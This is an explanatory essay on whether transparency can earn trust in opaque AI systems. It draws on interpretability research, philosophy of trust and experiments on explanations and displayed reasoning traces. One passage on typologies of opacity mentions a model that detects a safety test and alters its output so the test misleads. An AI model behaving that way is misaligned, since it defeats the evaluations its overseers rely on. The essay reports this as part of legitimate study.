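# Can transparency remain a trusted value when AI systems are opaque and data ownership is contested?

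## What do transparency, opacity and trust mean for AI?

In the debate about artificial intelligence, transparency means making information about an AI system available to people outside the organisation that built it. Anna Jobin and colleagues found in 2019 that transparency was the most common principle in published guidelines on AI ethics, as Aula and Erkkilä (2024) note in *AI and transparency*. Some people who ask for transparency want accountability, so that outsiders can discover harm and hold someone responsible. Others want trust, because they think people have better grounds for relying on a system if they can see how it came about and how it works. These aims can conflict, because a government that promotes trust in AI wants the public to accept it, while accountability sometimes gives the public reasons to refuse.

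Trust in AI faces two difficulties. Nobody can yet fully explain how large AI models reach their outputs, and developers, authors and the people described in the training data disagree about who may control it.

An illustrator suspects that a developer (the organisation that trains a model and releases it) used her drawings to train an image generator. A bank rejects a man's loan application because of its model's output. Both ask for transparency, but she needs a record of what the developer collected and where it came from, while he needs to know which facts in his own file counted against him. A complete inventory of the bank's training data might reveal a pattern of bias against people like him, but it would not tell him which facts those were. Similarly, an explanation of why the image generator drew a particular picture would not tell her whether her work was in the training data. Aula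 and Erkkilä likewise distinguish the data that developers use to train a system from the operational data behind an individual decision.

### Training and weights

The models behind chatbots and image generators are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units, called neurons, joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how the weights are set by training rather than by hand. The network receives an example and produces an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In pre-training, which gives a model its broad knowledge, this process repeats for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model with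 more specialised data and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify. A company then combines the model with other software, such as a filter for harmful content or a chat window, to make a working system. This may not be the company that trained the model, so the bank in the example may know little about the origins of the software it uses.

A full list of the weights would seem to be the most complete disclosure possible. A small invented example shows why it explains so little. Suppose the bank scored applicants with one formula:

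score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

Anyone can read the two weights and see that debt lowers the score. Now put two neurons between the inputs and the score, each of which passes on its total if the total is positive and passes on zero if it is not:

A = max(0, 2 × income − 3 × debt)

B = max(0, debt − income)

score = 4 × A − 5 × B

An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 (in the bank's units) gets A = 5, B = 0 and a score of 20. One more unit of debt would lower that score by 12 points. An applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3 gets A = 0, B = 1 and a score of −5, and one more unit of debt would lower it by only 5. Neuron A's weights determined the first applicant's score but had no effect on the second's. To learn why the bank refused someone, a reader has to run that person's figures through the network and trace the calculation.

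This takes a minute with six weights, but large models have billions, in many layers, and their neurons aren't labelled. The list doesn't help the illustrator either. If her drawings were in the training data, each one slightly changed a great many weights, which millions of other pictures also changed.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an idea of how much work it takes to interpret a neural network. The company's researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. They then looked for the parts of the models responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. They found a handful of connections that did this. The model could still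 do the task when they removed everything else, and it failed when they removed those few connections. This explains how the model does the task, but the task is a very small one. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero also reduced capability, and large parts of even these small models remained uninterpreted.

Researchers disagree about how much harder larger networks are to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most single neurons are understandable with good tools, even in models with trillions of weights. In preliminary checks of one open model, roughly 90 per cent of the units had one main job. A similar project in 2023 interpreted about 1.7 per cent. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters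 (2026) accepts much of this but replies that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it holds for their unpublished designs. Meanwhile, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully, now gives priority to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing each neuron's job doesn't explain why thousands of them together produced one answer. All these researchers rely on running models and experimenting on them. Published weights let outsiders do such experiments, which is very useful to a laboratory but almost no help to a loan applicant.

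### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot know or understand how it works. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. Aula and Erkkilä adopt her division because policymakers can use it to identify where to intervene.

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to understand. An organisation knows how its system works, or what went into it, and chooses not to tell. It may want to avoid criticism or protect a trade secret (information the law protects because its secrecy gives it commercial value). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Frank Pasquale's studies of financial and search algorithms, whose operators chose to conceal systems that were not too complex to understand. A legal duty to publish the information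 or allow an inspection is a simple remedy in principle, but developers who face ownership claims over their data have a reason to resist it.

Publishing information does not overcome a lack of expertise. Most people cannot read computer code or a technical data sheet, and they have no time to learn. The remedy is education, plainer writing, or specialists who read the material for the public. Aula and Erkkilä stress that many transparency measures have no critical audience, meaning people with enough knowledge and resources to challenge what they find.

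Some models are too large and complex for even specialists to understand. Requiring an organisation to publish a dense network, or teaching people to program, will not make the network readable. An organisation can use a simpler model for decisions that people must be able to follow, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. The bank, for example, could return to its one-line formula. Otherwise, researchers have to develop methods that extract explanations from complex models, or test a model on many cases and judge it by the results.

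A single system is often opaque in all of these ways, so fixing one leaves the others in place. If a court made the bank publish its weights, the applicant could not read them, and an engineer he hired could read them but not explain the refusal. Disclosure can even make matters worse, because very large releases of data may hide whatever mattered to the algorithm, a risk that Aula and Erkkilä mention.

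Later typologies add to Burrell's. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity "shallow" when it comes from power structures and "standard" when it comes from the method of processing. It adds a "deep" kind, which concerns the information in the data and how well conclusions about it hold up under new methods or additional data. For example, a developer may honestly describe a data set as anonymous and turn out to be wrong when someone combines it with another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds "adversarial" opacity, which arises when a model detects a safety test and changes its output, so the test itself gives misleading results.

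### Disclosure, explanation and inspection

Information about AI reaches outsiders by different routes, and the routes differ in who receives it and what the recipient can do with it.

Disclosure is information that a developer or user of AI publishes about a system, its data or its use. Everyone gets the same text. Journalists can quote it, competitors and researchers can compare it with other evidence, and the illustrator can search it for the websites where she posts her work. But the publisher usually decides what to include, and most readers cannot check it.

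An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, and its natural recipient is the person the output affects. A refused loan applicant can use an explanation to correct a wrong figure, contest the decision, or pay off a debt and apply again, but only if it matches the process that produced the refusal. Explanations can also help people who use a model for their work. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't make the model more accurate, but it helps a loan officer know when to rely on it.

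Access for inspection lets chosen outsiders examine the system or the records behind it. They can run tests that the developer did not select and see material that is withheld from the public to protect privacy or trade secrets. Such an examination is an audit when it applies a stated standard and the examiner did not build the system. Some audits need no cooperation from the developer, since an auditor can submit many inputs and look for bias in the results. The public receives only the auditor's findings, so it has to decide whether to trust the auditor.

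### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a borrower with only one bank may rely on its model without trusting it.

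Trustworthiness means being reliable, honest and competent in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone believes it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) describes trust as a characteristic of the user and trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system in relation to a task. Because of this difference, Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who talks about trusting AI should state the "contract", meaning the behaviour the person is counting on. The loan applicant counts on the model to judge him correctly, while the illustrator counts on the developer to tell the truth about its sources. That kind of honesty is a quality of people and organisations, and a model's accuracy is no evidence of it.

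People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted the automated navigation too much and did not intervene when it failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Even someone with the right general attitude can fall short of this, for instance by trusting a good system and a mediocre one almost equally, or by trusting every function of a system when only one deserves it.

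Users can probably have calibrated trust in an AI system because of its record, even if they don't understand how it works. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that a perfectly safe system which no stakeholder understands will meet either blind acceptance or blanket rejection. This seems too strong if it means that each user must understand the system. Jacovi and colleagues compare two reasons for trusting a doctor. One patient trusts her because she justifies her advice with respectable studies, and another because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. The second patient doesn't need to understand her reasoning, but he does need her record to be accurate and to cover cases like his own. Successful explanations of AI give users the first kind of reason, and tests and audits give them the second.

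Jacovi and colleagues also give a test for whether trust has the right cause. They call trust warranted when a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose a user trusts a model because its screen design looks expensive. If the predictions became much worse but the design stayed the same, the user would trust the model as before. That trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. The researchers suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again.

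The same reasoning applies to openness. A reassuring document gives readers a reason to prefer a careful developer only if a careless or dishonest one, or one with a worse system, would have published something different or been caught. Well before current AI systems existed, the philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related argument about public institutions, that the aim should be well-placed trust and not simply more trust. The question for AI is therefore when openness gives people good reason to trust.

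## Why was transparency expected to earn trust, and does the argument hold?

The belief that openness keeps powerful people honest is much older than computing. In 1766 Sweden gave publishers a statutory right to see government records, and in the 1790s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, place both at the start of the modern ideal of transparency. In the twentieth century the American judge Louis Brandeis called sunlight the best disinfectant. By 2011 the British government hoped that "armchair auditors" would go through its published data and hold public authorities to account, as Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023) recount in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*.

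Bentham wanted publicity because he distrusted officials. He thought lawmakers should presume that everyone in power is disposed to abuse it, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen notes in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022). On this view openness is what people need when they cannot trust. The hope that it will also produce trust needs a longer argument, which for AI goes roughly like this:

1. The developer, or the organisation that uses the system, releases information about it.
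2. The people deciding whether to trust the system can understand the information.
3. They can tell whether it is true.
4. They can act on it, for instance by complaining or by refusing to use the system.
5. So their trust will rise and fall with the system's trustworthiness.

The last line is the conclusion, and it fails if any of the others is false. The argument also has an unstated assumption, that releasing information doesn't change the conduct it describes. Experiments can show whether disclosure affects people's trust, but the argument is about whether disclosure gives them good reason to change their minds.

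### Who chooses what to release

An organisation can release its original records, such as minutes and data sets, or only describe them. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that AI policy has drifted from releasing records towards describing them, which lets the body under scrutiny decide what everyone else sees. In an older example they give, the European Central Bank was under pressure to be more open, but it resisted giving access to raw information and offered to structure and explain it for the public instead.

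AI makes selective disclosure easier, because the company that builds a model often supplies the software that explains it. Busuioc and her colleagues point out that different explanation methods may identify different facts as crucial to the same decision. Suppose one method gives a refused loan applicant's debt as the decisive factor, and another gives his postcode. A bank that doesn't want to discuss postcodes can choose the first explanation without saying anything false.

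The three researchers found the same problem in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft would have required developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions with accuracy figures and known limitations, but developers could have done this without revealing anything about how the systems worked internally. Legislators changed the text before adopting it, so the details of this criticism apply only to the draft.

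Releasing records doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a developer decides which records to keep and can release far too many. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that has to share its files and prints them all out, so that investigators must search hundreds of reams of paper by hand. Bates and colleagues found how much outsiders depend on organisations for information when they tried to write plain accounts of data systems at three British public bodies, the Department for Work and Pensions, the BBC and the National Health Service. One of the main obstacles was that the organisations had more information than the researchers, even though the researchers worked in partnership with some of them. Bates and colleagues propose that outsiders help decide what becomes public. The premise that developers release information helps the argument only if something like this happens,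 because otherwise the public learns what the developer would have been happy to tell it anyway.

### Seeing without knowing

Ananny and Crawford's main objection is that people can see a system without understanding it. In 2015 Google's photo application labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. The engineers had complete access to the design but still could not say exactly where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford add that even the code, training data and test data would give only a snapshot of a system that changes with new data and users. They want investigators to look "across" a system, at the people and institutions that use it as well as the code. For the bank's model, investigators would ask who set the threshold for refusal and whether loan officers ever overrule the score.

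This is good advice, but looking inside a model can still be useful. Busuioc and colleagues reply that although ordinary citizens may learn nothing from a released model, journalists, academics and regulators can learn a great deal and warn everyone else. Journalists have already exposed problems in secret models by reconstructing them from the outside, but this work is slow and imprecise, and disclosure would have made it easier. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom* that algorithms can't be held to account without such a critical audience.

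The premise about understanding is therefore false for most people but can be true for specialists. That is enough if there are specialists with access to the system, but sometimes even the organisation using it has neither the specialists nor the access. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefit, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families went bankrupt and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not see the algorithm's inputs. The country's Court of Auditors reported that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred its questions to the supplier.

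Making information easy to understand can also make it harder to check. Few people can read raw records, but a short explanation gives the developer much more control over what readers learn than the records would. The obvious response is to publish the explanation and let specialists compare it with the records.

### Deception and checking

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, extracts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that deception is the real threat to trust and that secrecy often does it no harm, so a reform that reduces secrecy may do nothing for trust. She points out that people trust relatives, friends and doctors who keep a great deal private. A club secretary who announces the wrong date for a meeting by mistake may annoy the members, but betrays them only by giving the wrong date deliberately to deceive them.

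Transparency may even do harm. Head teachers and employers who know that others will read their references may write bland ones, and a large amount of unsorted material can leave readers more confused than before. O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and make some checks on it. Finding the same claim in many places is not such a check. She recalls that Socrates preferred conversation to writing because he didn't want his words to reach people who couldn't question him. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a later briefing, describes transparency as merely putting content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, follow or assess it.

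An invented example shows how much depends on checking. Suppose there are 200 developers of image generators, of whom 100 license every picture they use and 100 do not. All those that license every picture publish a statement saying so. If nobody can check, perhaps 90 of the others publish the same statement. The illustrator who reads one of these 190 statements should think it about 53 per cent likely to be true, hardly better than the 50 per cent she would have guessed without it. Now suppose inspectors compare the statements with the companies' files, and large fines leave only 10 developers willing to lie. The same statement is now about 91 per cent likely to be true.

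O'Neill's historical argument is weaker. She observes that trust seemed to fall in the years when transparency increased, but this doesn't show that transparency was the cause. She also doubts that trust declined at all, since people who tell pollsters they mistrust an institution often keep relying on it, and in 2017 she wrote that polls showed little change. Her point about checking doesn't depend on this history, and I think it is the most damaging objection to the original argument.

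Secrecy still matters because, as O'Neill accepts, some kinds of it support deception. A developer that refuses to list its sources has not lied to the illustrator, but it has withheld the records that would expose a lie. The premise that people can tell whether information is true holds only where someone independent can examine evidence the developer did not write for publication.

### Acting on the information

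The refused applicant may understand the bank's disclosure perfectly and still have nowhere else to borrow. The illustrator may learn that a developer copied her drawings and have no way to remove them from the model. Ananny and Crawford mention data brokers, which trade in personal information, as an industry that has so far withstood public exposure. They also cite David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting, who warns that the public may become more cynical if corruption continues after it is exposed. Bates and colleagues report related research on how companies use jargon and diversion to encourage "digital resignation", the futility many people feel about what companies do with their data.

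A person with no alternative can't adjust their reliance, whatever they come to believe. O'Neill makes a similar point about tap water, that using something is poor evidence of trust when people have no choice. But not every individual has to act. A regulator can order the bank to change its model, and a court can award damages to illustrators who never read a data sheet. The premise holds if somebody has the power to respond and a reason to use it.

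### What scrutiny does to conduct

The original argument assumes that disclosure doesn't change the behavior it reveals. Bentham and Nguyen both reject this assumption, holding that people act differently when they know others are watching. Bentham expected them to behave better, while Nguyen argues that experts may also do their jobs worse.

Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For years it rated them mainly on how little of their income they spent on staff and administration. Many people who run charities protested that this was a bad test, because beyond a certain point a charity that cuts its overheads can no longer hire the specialists it needs. But the test looks sensible, and Nguyen admits that he used it himself. Donors followed the ratings, so charities cut their overheads.

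O'Neill had expected experts under scrutiny to carry on as before and invent reasons for the public. Nguyen thinks many will not or cannot deceive, and will instead limit themselves to actions outsiders can understand. He once had to report his philosophy department's results to state legislators. The staff wanted students to become curious and intellectually humble, but the legislators tended to want graduation rates and graduates' incomes. He extends the argument to knowledge that comes from shared experience. An LGBTQ+ support group at a university had to justify the cost of a safe space to administrators who mostly did not share its members' experience and saw the space as discriminatory.

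Nguyen thinks scrutiny is worth the harm it does when the stakes are high and corruption is likely, and that scrutiny by fellow experts is less intrusive than scrutiny by the public. By these standards, there is a strong case for making developers show where their data came from. They have money at stake, and an illustrator doesn't need special expertise to understand whether a company had a licence for a drawing. His objection to transparency has more force against a single published safety score, because a developer whose customers compared models by that score would have a reason to train for the test and neglect dangers that are harder to measure.

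Deterrence, the effect that Bentham hoped for, does not need many readers. Suppose that ten specialists independently examine a developer's records, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a serious breach. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or about 89 per cent, even if no customer ever opens the file. A developer that knows this has a reason to avoid the breach, provided that exposure would cost it more than the breach would earn. If the records leave the breach out, though, each specialist's chance falls to zero, and a thousand more readers would make no difference. O'Neill and Bardrick accept that transparency creates some incentive to meet expected standards, while denying that this is enough. How strong the incentive is for AI developers is an empirical question.

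A more modest version of the argument still holds. Openness gives people good reason to trust a system if outsiders have a say in what the developer releases, if specialists can understand the material and test it against independent evidence, and if someone can penalize the developer for falsehood or harm. Most people then rely on the specialists and may know nothing about the system themselves. O'Neill saw that this moves the problem to auditors and examiners, who need to be trustworthy too. She thinks there is no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians, and that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

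### Transparency as something owed

Someone who accepts all these objections can still defend transparency, because people may be entitled to information whether or not it makes them more trusting. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of schools in Washington, D.C., where in 2009 the city introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used the results in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

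Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy". People need some say in the rules that govern them, and they need to be able to plan their lives to meet those rules and to challenge mistakes. They need this most in hierarchical institutions that they cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders. A loan applicant who gets no explanation cannot plan how to meet the lender's rules or challenge a mistake in the decision.

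On this account, he is owed an explanation of the rules, including what justifies them and how they produce decisions across the population. Vredenburgh adds that experts should provide it free of charge, which partly addresses the problem of understanding. Her argument applies as much to a human bureaucracy with impenetrable rules as to AI, and she illustrates it with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero dies without learning the charge against him.

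Institutions often object that people will use such information to game the system. Busuioc and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's reply that if a credit score is well designed, the way to game it is to get out of debt, which is what the lender wants. The objection is more serious for scores based on poor proxies, such as a household's water use as a sign of benefit fraud, but those scores may not deserve protection.

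Other philosophers doubt that self-advocacy can support such a general right. Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Carissa Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and can be independently checked. They argue that demanding such explanations makes decisions less accurate when the decision-maker, human or AI, has to discover the relevant criteria while deciding. They still think people are sometimes owed a full explanation, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

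The objection from accuracy seems stronger for some decisions than others. An employer choosing a research director may not know what she is looking for until she meets the candidates, but a bank that has already decided to judge people by income and debt can say so without making its decisions less accurate.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes are a good way to discover that a bank refuses one group too often, but a particular applicant can't learn from them that the bank has recorded a debt he paid off years ago.

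Transparency also has a political justification, which doesn't depend on anyone's plans or complaints. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge power over people. Opaque systems may make that impossible even when their decisions are good.

If transparency is owed for reasons like these, a loss of trust may be a sign that it is working. An applicant who learns that his bank relied on a false record should trust the bank less. The philosopher Stephen John has argued against any presumption of openness when scientists communicate with the public. Moore (2018) finds the case persuasive at first glance, but compares parts of it to the way doctors treated patients in the 1950s. The same comparison would apply to a bank that hid its reasons to keep its customers' confidence.

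### Asking more of machines than of people

Human beings are opaque too, so critics of AI may be asking for transparency that no loan officer could provide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine, proven accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully understood. Trials showing that the drugs helped were reason enough to use them. A hospital could use a diagnostic model on the same grounds.

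London's argument is convincing where someone can measure the results, but this is harder in lending than in medicine. A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figures omit the cases that applicants complain about. Accuracy also doesn't address the illustrator's complaint, which is about what the developer took.

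In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object to holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. A judge gives reasons for a ruling without having to explain what happened in her brain. They argue that if ordinary reasons are enough from a judge, similar reasons should be enough from an algorithm. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard, and applied their argument to automated transport, among other cases.

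Two differences between people and models support holding models to a higher standard of transparency. First, a flaw in a widely used model affects applicants at every bank that buys it, while a loan officer's private prejudice affects the applicants she sees. Second, when a loan officer gives "too much debt" as her reason, the applicant shares enough background with her to guess what she would decide next time. A model that outputs the same phrase may be responding to something that is only correlated with debt.

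Vredenburgh's position avoids part of the quarrel because she would hold human institutions to the same demand. If the applicant is owed the rule that led to his refusal, he is owed it whether a loan officer or a machine refused him. But the machine's decisions are easier to test. An engineer can rerun the bank's model in seconds with only the applicant's debt changed, while a loan officer who saw him again would remember the first meeting. The bank therefore has a much weaker excuse for not knowing what its model responds to.

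## Do disclosure and explanation change how far people trust AI?

Experiments can test part of the argument that openness earns trust. Researchers typically show one group an explanation or a label, show another group neither, and compare their responses. The results can look contradictory, partly because researchers measure different things. Some ask people how much they trust a system, while others ask how much they trust a person who has used AI, such as a professor who marked essays with it. Others measure reliance, usually by counting how often people accept the AI's answers, which may not match the trust they report.

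### Trust in a system

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how far people trusted it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with explainability:

0.20² = 0.04

or about 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent goes with something else, such as the system's record, its maker's reputation or the user's temperament.

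The average also hides real differences between the studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that these differences, rather than chance, account for about 78 per cent of the variation in results, so some explanations probably affect trust much more than others. Most of the systems studied were older ones that classify or predict, not chatbots. Atf and Lewis also describe their selection of studies inconsistently. They write that they excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics, but they count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews. It would be unwise to rely on the exact average, though it would be hard to reconcile with a strong general effect.

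One of the cases they describe suggests that the rest of people's trust may come from who they think built the system. In Vienna, Florian Cech and a colleague worked with residents on a digital platform that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it had little effect on whether they intended to use the platform. They trusted it mainly because they believed it had been built by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

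Explanations could still be useful despite their weak correlation with trust. A perfect explanation would raise people's trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so its average effect across equal numbers of both might be zero. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, that interpretable models may create distrust and simply let users decide whether to trust them. To find out whether explanations help users decide well, researchers need to know when the AI was right.

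### Accepting right and wrong answers

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, its users accept 80 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
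| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All answers accepted | 74 | 86 |

The company's users now accept 14 errors instead of 10. They have also become worse at telling good answers from bad, as the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20. A company that looked only at acceptance would see accepted answers rise from 74 to 86 and might conclude that its explanations had earned trust.

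Users may still be better off. The explanations led them to accept eight more right answers and four more wrong ones, which is a net benefit unless accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. It probably doesn't in a pub quiz, but in a diagnosis it may do far more harm than that. The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it had been right on only 50 questions, the same explanations would have led users to accept five more right answers and ten more wrong ones. Persuasive explanations therefore do the most damage when the system is least reliable.

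In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured these effects with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither. The last column below averages the participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

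| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65 per cent of people wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28 per cent if there was. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

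The people who saw no explanation agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because of the choice of questions. The researchers used surprising facts that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had got right, so the false answer often looked more plausible than the true one. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for easier questions. An "explanation" in this experiment was a set of facts supporting the answer, which need not describe how a model arrived at it.

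Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied on them less than on the consistent ones. For example, one of Theta's wrong answers stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. An explanation can thus help people catch a mistake, but only if the mistake shows in the text and they read it closely enough to notice.

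The success of sources fits Onora O'Neill's view that people place trust well when they can trace a claim and check it. But participants opened at least one link in fewer than three out of ten cases, and several said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and relevant. When links are not, trusting an answer because it has them could mislead people. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even though they only weakly supported the answer.

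Later experiments are partly consistent with this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against its source document. Those who also saw an AI-written explanation trusted the system more and accepted more of its answers than those who had only the document. Another aid, TopK, made people accept fewer answers, and they tended to rely on the AI too little.

By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could consult the evidence and often used it to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. This conflicts less with Kim and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because when Theta gave both an explanation and sources, people agreed with its wrong answers about as often as when it gave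 neither. Explanations seem most likely to mislead when readers have nothing to check them against.

### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show a reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before its final answer, or a summary of that text. Companies present this as a form of transparency, but a trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Even an accurate trace would be of little use to readers if it didn't help them recognize when to reject the answer.

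Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions. Everyone had help from an AI that got five of the ten right. People who saw only its answers solved 6.18 problems on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11, which is no real difference, but they rated their trust in the AI higher, at 3.83 on a five-point scale instead of 3.61. Both groups believed they had solved about eight. The researchers had predicted that reasoning traces would improve people's scores and that summaries would help them judge their own performance, but neither happened.

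A further group saw the full reasoning and did worse, solving 5.46 problems. This result is harder to interpret because the reasoning came from a different model, although the researchers chose problems on which the two models performed equally well. This group also had to press a button to see the final answer, which the others saw automatically. The lower score could come from the long text, the button or both. The comparison between answers and summaries is easier to interpret because both groups used the same model.

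A loan officer often has information that an AI model lacks, such as proof that an applicant repaid a debt still listed in his file. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested a similar situation with 752 people playing hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a personality rating, and the researchers told them explicitly that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

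The extra fact made participants more willing to overrule the AI, as it should have, but less so if they saw the AI's reasoning. On the later candidates, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw a short version of it and 81.7 per cent when they saw a long version. The extra fact improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by only 15.0 with the long version. So people still used what they knew, but the AI's reasoning drew some of their attention away from it. Chen and colleagues also found that the reasoning helped slightly with the earlier candidates, when the AI was the better judge and deferring to it was sensible.

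These effects are small, and the hiring task was artificial because a formula determined who deserved the job. Real managers might trust their own knowledge more. Still, people are often asked to supervise AI because they have information it lacks, and the experiment suggests that showing them the AI's reasoning can weaken that safeguard.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check an AI's answers. They gave secondary-school graduates, in five groups of 25, hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, together with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Those who saw only the answers accepted 60.4 per cent of the right ones and 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones, which is little better than guessing. Those who also saw a full reasoning trace accepted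 more of the right answers (75.0 per cent) but about the same share of the wrong ones (54.0 per cent).

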